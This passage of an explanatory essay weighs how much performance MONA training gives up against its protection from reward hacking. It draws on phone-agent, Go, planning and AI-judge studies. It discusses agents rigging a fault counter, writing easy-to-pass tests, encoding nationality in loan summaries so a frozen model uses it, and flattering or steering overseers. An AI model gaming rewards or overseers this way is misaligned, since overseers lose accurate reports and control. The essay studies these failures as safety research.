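Single-step training made the model better at individual steps but hardly improved its success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in real phone apps. It completed about 18 of them, compared with about 35 for the model trained on simulated episodes. Imitation followed by simulated episodes gave the best result, about 39 tasks (34.0 per cent). On the web tasks, the model with single-step training did worse than it had with no training.

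One task was to open a picture of a receipt in one app and type its transactions into a file in another. The single-step model produced a plan to switch to the second app, then stopped. The fully trained model retained the date, item and price over 12 steps and entered them correctly.

The prompt also affects the score. The untrained model completed 14.9 per cent of the AndroidWorld tasks with the prompt that Lu and colleagues used for this comparison, but they also list a score of 22.0 without that prompt. This difference is about half the gap between the two kinds of training, which used the same prompt.

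Much of the gap on phone tasks probably comes from differences between single-step training and MONA. If MONA itself lost this much performance, few developers would use it.

### Where the gap on phone tasks comes from

A phone often allows several routes to the same result, such as searching for a setting or finding it in a menu, but under Lu and colleagues' step scoring, an agent that took a different route from the expert earned at most half the points. This made the training resemble imitation, whereas a MONA overseer could have approved of either route. However, the model trained on simulated episodes was scored the same way, so the scoring alone can't explain the difference between the two models.

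In single-step training, the model was also always given a history of correct expert actions, but on a real phone it had to work from its own history, including its mistakes. Lu and colleagues consider this mismatch one of the two main causes of the failure, and several of their results support this view. Scores on a standard test, which gives the model the expert's history at every step, explained only 47 per cent of the variation in AndroidWorld scores between models. Scores on a test in which the model had to build on its own history explained 93 per cent. Another company's model, AgentCPM-GUI, got 69.2 per cent of steps right on the first kind of test, more than any version in the table, but completed only 16.4 per cent of the AndroidWorld tasks.

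The experiments with substituted actions also show how much performance depends on the history the model reads. With 1,000 training examples, the model completed 30.0 per cent of AndroidWorld tasks when each simulated episode ended at the model's first wrong action. Replacing each wrong action with the expert's, so that the model could practise the later steps, raised this to 34.5 per cent. When the substituted actions came with reasoning written by a different model, the result was 24.0 per cent, which Lu and colleagues attribute to differences between the two models' styles of reasoning.

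MONA can avoid this mismatch because its agent can act in the real environment, continue from its own mistakes and receive approval for what it does next. Chen and colleagues trained coding models one turn at a time, with familiar histories and accurate step scores. Ignoring later reward did not measurably reduce the models' performance, though a bad attempt did no lasting harm on that task.

In a test on phone tasks, Lu and colleagues kept the simulated episodes and changed only the discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. Setting γ to 0, which ignores later rewards, gave the worst performance of the values they tried, and they conclude that optimizing over a long horizon is essential. The best value was 0.5, at which the reward on the next step counts for half as much as the present one and a reward five steps ahead counts for about 3 per cent as much. Most of the benefit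 therefore came from looking only a few steps ahead, even though some tasks took 12 steps or more.

This is the strongest sign in these experiments that cutting off later reward hurts performance by itself, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much performance MONA loses. The training objective included a term for the whole episode, so γ = 0 may not have removed every influence of later steps on earlier ones. The experiment also didn't replace the missing reward with an overseer's approval.

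In the receipt task, the model writes down its reasoning at each step and reads it again later. The step score depended on the format and on the tap or keystroke, so with γ at 0 the model earned nothing extra for noting the price while the receipt was on the screen. With a longer horizon, training could reinforce the note because it led to a correct entry several steps later. An overseer could approve of the note directly, much as Lindner suggested having one check that the loan summaries were complete. The overseer would have to recognize that the price will be needed later, which would be easy for a receipt.

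*SOLAR-RL* (2026), a later paper on phone agents, argues that a single reward for a whole episode is too sparse for long tasks, and it builds on the semi-online approach with finer credit for each step. That credit takes the outcome into account, which MONA's approval is not allowed to do. UI-Genie, one of the methods the paper reviews, has something closer to MONA's overseer, a separate model that looks at the screen and scores individual steps. UI-Genie uses these scores to produce better training examples, but they could serve as approval if the model judged each step without knowing how the task ended.

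## Which tasks lose most and which lose little

A phone agent that doesn't note a price while the receipt is on the screen may be unable to finish its task, whereas a coding model can correct a bad program on its next turn. The same lapse by an overseer therefore reduces performance far more in the phone task than in the coding task.

### Good moves that look bad

An agent can lose a lot when a good step looks like a mistake, as in Farquhar and colleagues' example of AlphaGo's Move 37. Google Arts & Culture quotes an estimate, based on AlphaGo's calculations, that a human player had a one in ten thousand chance of choosing that move.

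That figure is about playing the move, but MONA depends on how highly an overseer rates it. Filan points out that experts took the move seriously once they saw it. He adds that Move 37 is still correct according to modern Go programs, but some of AlphaGo's other strange moves are not. So an overseer who distrusted AlphaGo's strange moves would sometimes have been right.

He thinks the new openings better illustrate what MONA might miss, although looking about ten moves ahead often shows why they work. An overseer who looked that far but considered only natural moves could still miss the program's answers, so the agent would have to show its intended replies and let the overseer try to refute each one.

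Human players did eventually learn from these ideas. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions a book about the innovations in Go theory that AlphaGo opened up to human masters. An overseer who had studied them would probably approve of openings that an overseer in 2015 would have rejected. But people learned these ideas from a program trained on the results of games, so this doesn't show that overseers would have accepted them without it.

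### A test with an amateur's judgement

A few famous moves can't show how much playing strength MONA would lose overall. Filan proposed a Go experiment that would measure this, with approval coming from the value function of a 5-dan amateur, who is much weaker than a professional.

In Go, only the end of the game brings a reward, so approval would determine what the program learned about every earlier move. Suppose an amateur gives the approval and thinks the usual move has a 52 per cent chance of winning. The amateur wouldn't have thought of a second move but would rate it at 56 per cent on seeing it. A third move is the best, but the amateur would rate it at 47 per cent. The program learns the second move. Over a whole game, it gains from every good move the amateur overlooks but can recognize, and loses from every move the amateur misjudges. Its final strength would show which effect is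 larger.

Filan suggested using an online Go program of about 5-dan strength instead of a person, perhaps with some ability to look ahead. Lindner noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist and that training such systems is no longer very hard. They thought a graduate student could plausibly do it, although volunteers might have to provide the computing power. Nobody seems to have published a result.

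The closest related work is a chess study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict the next move of a player with a given rating and how the game will probably end. They then occasionally replaced a player's move with the one that gave that player the best chances, assuming the player would make the remaining moves. MONA makes the same kind of one-step improvement when approval equals an expert's future reward.

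In a study with 20 players and 600 games, the replacements significantly improved the results of weak and intermediate players. For strong players, the replacements worked as well as moves from a top chess engine. A player's prospects in each position therefore contain useful information that the player doesn't fully use when choosing moves.

However, people still played most of the moves. In simulations, the method continued to beat competing methods when it replaced up to half of the moves, but Filan's program would choose every move this way. Narayanan and colleagues point out that their values are based on the assumption that a human will play the rest of the game, so they become less reliable as more moves are replaced. The values would also be too low for a difficult position that a stronger player could win.

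Two other results suggest that the amateur's judgement would need to be good and that looking ahead would help. According to *Learning to Play*, traditional Go programs that combined search with hand-written rules for evaluating positions were stuck at a mid-amateur level for some time. A 5-dan player's judgement is probably much better than those rules. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes a program that learned to evaluate positions on a small 9×9 board. When it chose the move leading to the position it rated highest, it improved steadily during training but remained weaker than a program that searched 200 simulated continuations. Its evaluations came from self-play, so this isn't a test of human approval either.

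### How much lookahead a task needs

An overseer may not need to play well to give useful approval. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that it is often enough to judge a move by how well a player would do by moving at random afterwards.

A simple algorithm was used to measure how much lookahead a task needs. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions. It runs each sequence *m* times, acting at random from the end of the sequence until the end of the task, and averages the total rewards. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

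With *A* available actions, the effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k \left[k + \log_A m_k\right]$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The measure therefore combines how far the algorithm must search with how hard it is to estimate what comes afterwards. For a task of *T* steps, the algorithm needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience.

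For example, suppose a task has 50 steps and three possible actions at each. If the algorithm needs to search only one step ahead and then play 81 random continuations, the effective horizon is 1 + log₃ 81 = 5. The algorithm needs 607,500 steps of experience, while there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of 50 actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated exact values for 155 tasks from Atari games, a collection of video-game levels called Procgen, and gridworlds. In 104 of them, or 67 per cent, it was optimal to always choose the action with the highest expected reward if all later actions were random. PPO, the common training algorithm also used in Camera Dropbox, found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks. This simple rule was optimal in 80 of those 95, but in only 24 of the 60 tasks that PPO failed to solve.

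In about two-thirds of these tasks, then, a MONA agent could have behaved optimally if its approval had equalled a random player's expected future reward. The overseer would only have had to know which action left a random player best off. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added a 25 per cent chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. The same one-step rule still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible performance in more than half of the tasks.

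These findings also help distinguish two kinds of delayed reward. Suppose each correct action is worth one point, but the agent receives all its points at the end. A correct first action still adds a point to the expected total if all later actions are random, so the effective horizon remains short. Now suppose a task has ten steps with three possible actions each, and only one sequence earns any reward. After a correct first action, random play succeeds on average once in 19,683 attempts, so an overseer who doesn't know the rest of the plan could hardly tell that it was the best one.

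A long delay before the reward is less of a problem than early steps that are worthless unless many later steps go right. Building a bridge is more like the second case, because a half-finished bridge is of little use. In a course, each good lesson may help a student somewhat even if the next one is bad.

The 67 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to real work. The researchers calculated the values from complete lists of each task's states and rewards, which an overseer of an engineering project doesn't have. The original tasks had no randomness and lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some to keep the number of states manageable. Few of these tasks probably require long effort before any benefit appears.

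### Building a tool for later

*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves a limit on short-sighted planning. The proof uses investments that provide no information themselves but make later discoveries possible, such as building a microscope to study a cell.

In one example, a planner has to find out whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It can take measurements that use few resources but are barely more accurate than a coin toss, or it can build a chain of tools, each of which requires the one before. The last tool allows an exact measurement, but building the tools gives no information about the bit. The planner looks *d* steps ahead and prefers actions that can provide more information within those steps for the resources they use.

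If the chain contains *d* + 1 tools, the exact measurement lies beyond the planner's horizon. Building the first tool then looks like wasted effort, so even a very weak measurement gets a higher score. The planner takes the weak measurement, faces the same choice again, and never starts building. A longer horizon would solve this problem, but any fixed horizon fails in the same way on some longer chain.

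The loss from never building tools can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead, building each of two tools carries a penalty of 3, and every measurement carries a penalty of 1. Building both tools and taking the exact measurement gives a total penalty of 7. If the inexact measurement is right 51 per cent of the time, reaching 99 per cent confidence with it takes roughly 5,600 measurements, and if it is right 50.5 per cent of the time, about 22,500.

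Hassoon and Dredze also tested planners on simulated circuits that required a chain of two tools, giving each planner a budget of 30. A planner that maximized immediate information relative to cost never built a tool and failed on all 100 circuits. A planner that accounted for the tools it would need succeeded on all 100, at an average cost of 9.2. When the low-cost measurements were informative enough, the short-sighted planner also succeeded, and at a lower cost.

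The theorem doesn't cover scores that give separate credit for capabilities useful beyond the horizon. Far-sighted approval can provide exactly this credit. In the example with two tools, suppose an overseer sets approval equal to minus the cost of finishing by the cheapest route:

| First action | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the first tool | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Take a cheap measurement | −1 | −7 | −8 |

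Purely myopic training favours the measurement that scores −1 over building the tool, which scores −3. Under MONA, the agent learns to build the tool even though it optimizes only one step. Once it has the first tool, the same calculation gives −4 for building the second and −5 for another such measurement, so it builds the second tool too.

The overseer needs to know more than that tools are useful. In another test, Hassoon and Dredze used a planner that counted only the cost of missing tools. It built the right tools but then wasted its budget on uninformative measurements, and failed on all 20 circuits. Another version always assumed that tools were necessary. When a direct measurement would have been enough, it spent 9.2 on average instead of 4.1. An overseer who approves of every impressive tool could cause similar waste.

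An overseer can easily supply the missing value for a familiar tool such as a microscope. Doing so is much harder in Byrnes's example of an AI inventing nanotechnology, because the useful investment may be a concept the overseer has never encountered. Hassoon and Dredze suggest that new concepts could act like tools, but their theorem covers only tools that make new measurements possible.

They also say that their examples don't show how common such chains are in real research, and they don't compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which can reinforce building the first tool only if the agent sometimes completes the chain. When they added occasional random choices to a short-sighted planner, it still failed every time if the easy measurements were weak enough. With 64 useless tools available at each stage, it spent most of its building effort on them. Ordinary training could have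 the same difficulty. MONA would then lose little by comparison, and could even do better if its overseer knew the right tool.

### What only results can reveal

In some tasks, even an expert cannot know which early choice is best. Suppose an agent has to choose one of ten recipes for a new material. One works 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, but the result appears several steps later. An agent that chooses at random succeeds 18 per cent of the time. Ordinary training can gradually reinforce the best recipe until the agent succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Under MONA, if the overseer gives all ten the same approval, training does not favour the best one.

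A MONA agent can still respond to results during a task. If it has time to test every recipe repeatedly, the overseer can approve of the tests and later approve of using the recipe that worked best. The overseer only needs to judge that the tests are sensible, without predicting which recipe will work best. But the agent has to repeat the tests in every new task, because training doesn't teach it which recipe to start with.

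The loss in task performance is largest when trials are slow or expensive, or when the agent gets only one attempt. For example, a company can't build several power stations and keep the best, as it could with versions of a web page. Direct evidence on such tasks is scarce. The phone agents did worst when training ignored later rewards, but they had no overseer who could recommend gathering information.

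### When the outcome can be checked exactly

Giving up outcome reward makes more sense when that reward is unreliable. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, chess has an exact definition of winning. StarCraft, a fast strategy game, has a fairly clear one, though people may also expect a program to limit its actions per minute. Conversation and general computer use are so open-ended that designers find it hard to write down what they want. MONA's protection is most useful in these open-ended settings and least useful in games such as chess.

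Machine-checked mathematics resembles chess in this respect. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a proof that passes is valid however strange it looks. Rejecting an unfamiliar but useful lemma would reduce performance and barely improve reliability. But the checker does not verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. An agent that also writes the statement could substitute an easier problem, much as the coding agent wrote tests that were easy to pass.

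How much performance MONA loses also depends on how developers divide the work into steps. If the agent writes a whole proof before the checker responds, the proof is one step and the checker's verdict is an immediate reward. MONA and ordinary training then have the same objective, so MONA loses no performance. The two can differ only when the agent works through several rounds, for instance by proving a lemma now that it will need for the main theorem later.

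### Easy judgements and reversible mistakes

Many everyday tasks have none of these difficulties. In Shah's example of booking a restaurant table, an overseer can usually tell which link leads towards a reservation, and the agent can go back after a wrong click.

Suppose a booking requires five correct clicks, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of clicking the wrong link each time it tries to make one. If it can always go back, each mistake wastes two clicks, and the booking takes about 6.1 clicks on average. If a wrong click ended the attempt, the agent would succeed only 59 per cent of the time. A task with 50 correct clicks would take about 61 clicks on average if the agent could always go back, but it would succeed only about 0.5 per cent of the time if a wrong click ended the attempt.

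The general error bounds have to allow for fatal mistakes, so they are too pessimistic for tasks like booking a restaurant. Some steps in a booking are still harder to reverse, such as paying a nonrefundable deposit. Developers could ask the overseer to take more care over those steps. One commenter also suggested letting the overseer see the result of an action and undo it where possible.

Shah's example is an illustration, not an experiment, but coding models trained one turn at a time have had good results, which support the same point.

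The loss can also be small because the model already takes good early steps. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The results were much the same, and the researchers think this was because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The model's existing behavior seems to have mattered more than the accuracy of the approval. A task that required an unfamiliar first step would be a harder test.

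MONA can produce better work than ordinary training when the outcome reward is badly specified and ordinary training finds the flaw, as happened in the coding experiment.

Real tasks often combine these features. Booking a table is easy to judge until the agent has to pay, and an engineering project may include both routine purchases and the invention of a new tool. The expected losses below are relative to ordinary training that succeeds in learning the task:

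| Feature of the task | Expected loss in true performance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps look bad or pointless to the overseer | Large | Moderate for Go openings, from Filan's account; nobody seems to have run his test |
| Only results can show which early step is best | Large if the agent can't run trials during the task | Weak; mainly argument |
| The agent must build something whose later use the overseer doesn't foresee | Large | Strong for purely myopic planning, from Hassoon and Dredze's theorem; weak on how often this happens |
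| The agent must build something whose later use the overseer understands | Small | Moderate; constructed tests of planning, not of MONA |
| Reward comes late, but good early steps help even a clumsy player | Small if approval reflects this | Moderate; Laidlaw and colleagues studied games and gridworlds with exact values |
| A program can check the outcome exactly | Depends on the steps, but avoiding reward hacking offsets little of it | Strong as an argument; little direct measurement |
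| Steps are easy to judge | Small | Moderate; simple experiments and everyday examples |
| The agent can undo mistakes | Small | Moderate; good results in coding, but the restaurant booking is only an illustration |
| The outcome reward is badly specified and training can exploit it | Small, or a gain | Strong in Farquhar and colleagues' constructed tasks; weak elsewhere |

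## Whether lost performance can be regained without losing the protection

A MONA agent is most likely to perform poorly when a task needs an early step whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Developers can try to recover the lost performance by giving the agent longer steps, by letting a few later rewards reinforce the present step, or by improving the overseer's approval. The first two methods, and some versions of the third, also make it easier for the agent to learn the reward hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

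### Longer steps

The score for a step reinforces everything the agent did during it, so a longer step lets the agent learn a longer plan. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier about tempering, and the overseer can't tell whether the question is worth asking. If developers extend the step until the supplier has replied and the agent has revised its design, the overseer can judge the revised design. A high score then also reinforces the question that led to it.

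But the agent can do more harm in a longer step. It could lie to the supplier or hide a flaw in a week's worth of drawings, and MONA doesn't discourage a hack that fits within one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the longest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well short of the time the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. A weak agent might safely work for a long time between judgements, but the limit for a strongly superhuman agent could be very short, and nobody knows what it is.

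Lindner similarly told Filan that developers should choose the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. They would look for this limit by working out how an agent might evade oversight and testing how well overseers judge work of different lengths. Lindner expects that arguments alone can show a range of lengths to be safe, and that only tests can support a further range. Filan pointed out that the limit also depends on the kind of harm, since an agent needs very little time to flatter its overseer.

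The error bound of 2*T*ε gives a rough idea of when longer steps help performance. They improve the guarantee only if the overseer's errors grow by a smaller factor than the step length. Suppose a project takes 48 hours and success is worth 1. With one-hour steps and errors of at most 0.01, the largest possible loss is 2 × 48 × 0.01 = 0.96. With eight-hour steps, the overseer makes only six judgements, and the largest possible loss falls to 0.6 if the errors grow to 0.05 but rises to 1.2 if they grow to 0.1.

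The errors probably grow faster when the agent can react to outside events during the step. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a series of steps is harder to evaluate than a single step of the same total length, because the agent can react to what happens between steps. If a plan has five actions and either of two things can happen after each of the first four, an overseer judging the plan in advance has to consider 16 possible sequences of events. An hour of uninterrupted design work involves no such events, so developers can probably lengthen that kind of step more safely than one that includes messages to suppliers.

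### Longer horizons

Developers can instead keep the steps short and let the rewards of the next few steps reinforce the present one. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M*-step myopia. The agent learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j,a_j)\right] + r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})$$

The sum is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it stops after *M* further steps and approval stands in for all later rewards. When *M* is 0, the agent optimizes the immediate reward plus approval, which is essentially MONA. When *M* reaches the end of the episode, there are no later rewards for approval to replace, so the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

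Lowering the discount factor γ also shortens the horizon, but only gradually. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 12 per cent of its value, so a hack that earns a reward of 10 at that distance adds 1.2 to the score of its first step. A cutoff at *M* < 20 steps reduces this to zero and can still give nearby rewards their full weight.

In the earlier software example, a patch earns 1 immediately and a redesign earns 3 at the third step. When *M* is 2, the sum covers all three rewards, so the agent learns to redesign even if the overseer sees no point in it. But rigging the fault counter also earns 3 at the third step, so the agent can learn that just as easily.

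Under the formula, the overseer also cannot directly object to the first step of the rigging, because approval applies only after the rewards in the sum. In their gridworld experiments, Farquhar and colleagues instead added approval to the reward at every step within the horizon. The overseer's objections then count, but the agent also sums approval over several steps, and Knox and Stone found that summing generous ratings can teach an agent to walk in circles.

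The horizons of successive steps also overlap. With *M* at 2, the agent's first choice counts rewards up to step 3, but the agent learns to choose at step 3 based on rewards up to step 5. The score for the first choice therefore depends on later behaviour that aims at more distant rewards. Farquhar and colleagues can't predict the effects, though they expect them to be less harmful than those of optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

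A longer horizon is most useful when good plans are rewarded sooner than hacks, as they were in Camera Dropbox. The phone agents also got most of their benefit from looking only a few steps ahead. But performance drops most when agents need to do work that is rewarded much later, such as building a chain of tools. A horizon long enough to cover that delay would also allow many hacks.

### Six sources of approval

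Developers can also leave the steps and the horizon alone and change where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of approval | What the agent can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone after this action | Steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out | The agent misses steps that only a better planner could use |
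| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see | The agent can make a bad step look good |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market, makes the forecast | Steps whose value only the predictor can see | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the resulting reward becomes approval | Steps that turn out to help the overseer, even if nobody knows why | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
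| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost any strategy that works in the simulator | So do almost all hacks that work there |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Anything that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach | MONA gives no protection |

Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer the second option and used it in their main language-model experiments. They see little point in the fifth, because developers could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator. The fifth option rules out only hacks that exploit something the simulator leaves out.

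Performance and risk tend to rise together in this list because the observed reward can be the same for an unfamiliar good plan and for a hack. Suppose approval is a mixture of the overseer's own judgement *J* and the observed reward *R* that eventually follows:

$$r^A = (1-\beta)J + \beta R$$

The patch again earns 1 immediately and nothing later. A good redesign and a rigged counter each earn nothing now and 5 later, and the overseer sees no value in either, so *J* is 0 for both. Both score 5β, so each beats the patch once β exceeds 0.2. Any β high enough for the agent to learn the redesign also lets it learn to rig the counter.

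If the overseer finds touching the counter suspicious and gives it a *J* of −2, rigging the counter scores 7β − 2 and beats the patch only when β exceeds about 0.43. With β between 0.2 and 0.43, the agent can learn the redesign but not the hack. Some dependence on outcomes can therefore be useful if the overseer is better at noticing hacks than good plans. But MONA is mainly meant to protect people who can't notice the hacks.

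The first three options don't use outcomes. They differ in how much whoever makes the forecast understands, so moving from the second to the third could improve performance without giving up MONA's basic condition. This creates a new danger, because the overseer has to trust the forecaster. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary contains hidden signs of nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

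Filan pointed out that an overseer can be in most danger with moderate foresight. An overseer who doesn't foresee a hack's reward has no reason to approve of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the method will object. But an overseer who foresees only the reward may approve the hack. Better forecasts could therefore make an overseer less safe before making them safer. Lindner thinks the middle case is less likely than the other two, because he finds it hard to imagine someone predicting the future well without noticing that the path to it is bad. But he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

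### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to the fourth option in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, one that training didn't change, to accept or reject the application. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. An agent trained this way can't coordinate with its own later decisions, so the arrangement might seem to keep MONA's protection.

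The unwanted use of nationality returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account, even though training optimized only a single step. The researchers confirmed this with the same test, changing only the applicants' nationalities. The frozen model now made the later decisions in place of the agent, but the agent's summary was still rewarded for the outcome of those decisions.

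Another of their tests helps explain why this happened so easily. They took summaries from the agents in the main experiment and compared the reward for each agent's own decisions with the reward for a frozen model's decisions. They expressed the difference as a percentage of the agent's reward. For the MONA agent it was about 50 per cent, because the agent wrote neutral summaries and then learned to make good decisions from them. For the ordinary agent it started low and rose to a similar level.

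Ordinary training therefore first produced summaries that influenced a model that had not been specially trained, and only later produced a strategy that depended on both steps working together. Replacing the agent with a frozen model blocks the second strategy but not the first, which is easier to find. A person finishing the task instead might be harder to influence, but would need to watch for something the monitor in this experiment also missed.

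### Better-informed overseers

The safest way to regain performance is to help the overseer see the value of a step before anyone knows how it turns out. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 before rating it. Filan thought this would be hard to set up. He also noted that commentators on the match didn't see why the move was the best, so a team might approve of such a move without ranking it above the alternatives.

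In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how discussion affects judgements of this kind. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with the other pair's, so two people who merely talked each other into the same opinion wouldn't raise agreement. Agreement was 53 per cent before discussion, and 68 per cent among preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence afterwards.

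Part of this improvement came from leaving out the less confident judgements. A MONA overseer can't leave out steps, though they could give a neutral score when unsure. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, a mistake that discussion can easily fix. The figures also measure agreement rather than foresight. Nobody carried out the proposals, so both pairs could have preferred a project that would have failed.

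Shah recommends letting the overseer see a step's immediate result. MONA already allows that outcome to count, and showing it to the overseer doesn't give the agent an incentive to influence later outcomes. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study that suggests how useful seeing results can be. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents published 936 research papers. When evaluation relied only on the papers' text, the agents often overstated null findings and missed errors in their experimental code. One group of agents founded a journal that ran the code and data, which caught flaws that AI reviewers of the text had missed.

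Running the code shows whether it works, but the overseer still has to use foresight to judge whether the project needed it. This method also becomes less safe as steps get longer, because more of the task's outcome then counts as an immediate result. If one step covers the whole task, the overseer is grading the outcome.

Christiano proposes that earlier agents assist the overseer of a later one. He has argued that the overseer doesn't need to know how an action will turn out, only what the agent could have known when choosing it. For example, if an agent chooses the supplier that looks sounder of two, and that supplier unexpectedly goes bankrupt, the overseer was still right to approve the choice. Assistants that have studied the same material as the agent could help an overseer meet this standard without using outcomes.

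Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods of this kind, known as scalable or amplified oversight, because these could also catch hacks within a single step. They expect all the methods proposed so far to work only up to a point. The combination could regain performance because an overseer with good assistants would recognize more valuable steps and, as Filan and Lindner discussed, could judge longer ones.

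### AI overseers in late 2026

How much assistants would help depends on how well AI systems can judge a step in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, which the same coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from the results. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as these experts (with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of their average cost per run. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

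When a model chooses its sixth experiment, it knows the results of the first five but not of the sixth. A MONA overseer judging a proposed experiment would be in the same position, so the models' performance on this test is encouraging. But a model can also do well on the test by quickly abandoning a bad choice once it sees the result, which wouldn't help an overseer who has to judge the choice beforehand. The models also worked on problems that people had chosen for them.

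Models seem to be worse at choosing the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to the Russian-language news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers consider themselves better than the agents they use at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them doubted that the advantage in choosing ideas would last long.

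Models also fell short on a wider range of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round, in which the tasks included planning research projects and the best models averaged 65 per cent of the available marks.

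In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues tested how well models choose between research ideas. They selected 92 pairs of research proposals on which researchers had clear preferences, and estimated that another researcher would agree with 77 per cent of those preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with 60 per cent, and two other leading models did little better than chance. Each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with 69 per cent. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. A MONA overseer could use far more resources for each judgement.

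Asking many AI judges would help if they made independent mistakes. If each of eleven judges is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

One mistake models share is a preference for their own work, and making them more capable may not remove it. A study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that advanced capabilities didn't reduce the preference and could make it worse.

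This bias might do less damage in MONA training than expected, because the overseer mostly compares the agent's attempts with one another, and adding the same bonus to all of them doesn't change their order. It does harm when the agent tries a step that looks unlike the overseer's own work. An overseer built from a copy of the agent could underrate that step just because it is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar steps are the ones a better overseer should help the agent learn.

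### Judges that have learned from outcomes

An AI judge can also bring back outcome incentives without seeing the results of the actions it scores. Developers commonly train language models on the results of whole tasks, so a model used as a judge may already have learned which kinds of steps tend to earn reward.

Suppose developers train a judge to predict the observed reward that follows a step. While exploring, the agent rigs the fault counter in one episode out of 1,000 and earns a reward of 3, whereas a patch earns 1. The judge learns that touching the counter predicts a high reward and begins to approve of it. One-step training then teaches the agent to rig the counter every time. The results of earlier episodes reached the agent through the judge, even though no action's approval depended on that action's own result.

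Judges should be allowed to learn from some outcomes, because people acquire much of their foresight that way, as Go players did with AI's new openings. The risk is greatest when a judge learns to predict a reward that the agent can hack, and when it keeps learning from that same agent's episodes. Developers could instead train the judge on cases where people have carefully checked true performance, and then stop updating it. They could also require the judge to explain why a step should help, so that a person could reject a bad reason. But if the agent keeps learning after the judge stops, the judge will fall behind, and the agent will again start to miss strategies that the judge can't recognize.

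### Quantilization and conservative agents

Lindner and Filan also compared MONA with other ways of making an agent optimize less aggressively. Conservative agents avoid unfamiliar actions that might turn out badly. In one version that Filan described, the agent believes that rewards can range from 0 to 1 billion but always receives at least 900 million, so it has little to gain from an unusual action and a great deal to lose. Another version hands control to a person whenever it expects a low reward, which guarantees that it does at least as well as the person would. Another approach is to choose the best action among those a person might have taken.

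Filan expects most of these conservative agents to perform worse than MONA. Lindner broadly agrees, because he thinks it is hard to make an agent safe in this way without also preventing it from planning ahead. Approval gives a MONA agent a reason to plan. It can also encourage actions that no person would have taken, and the third kind of conservative agent rules out such actions.

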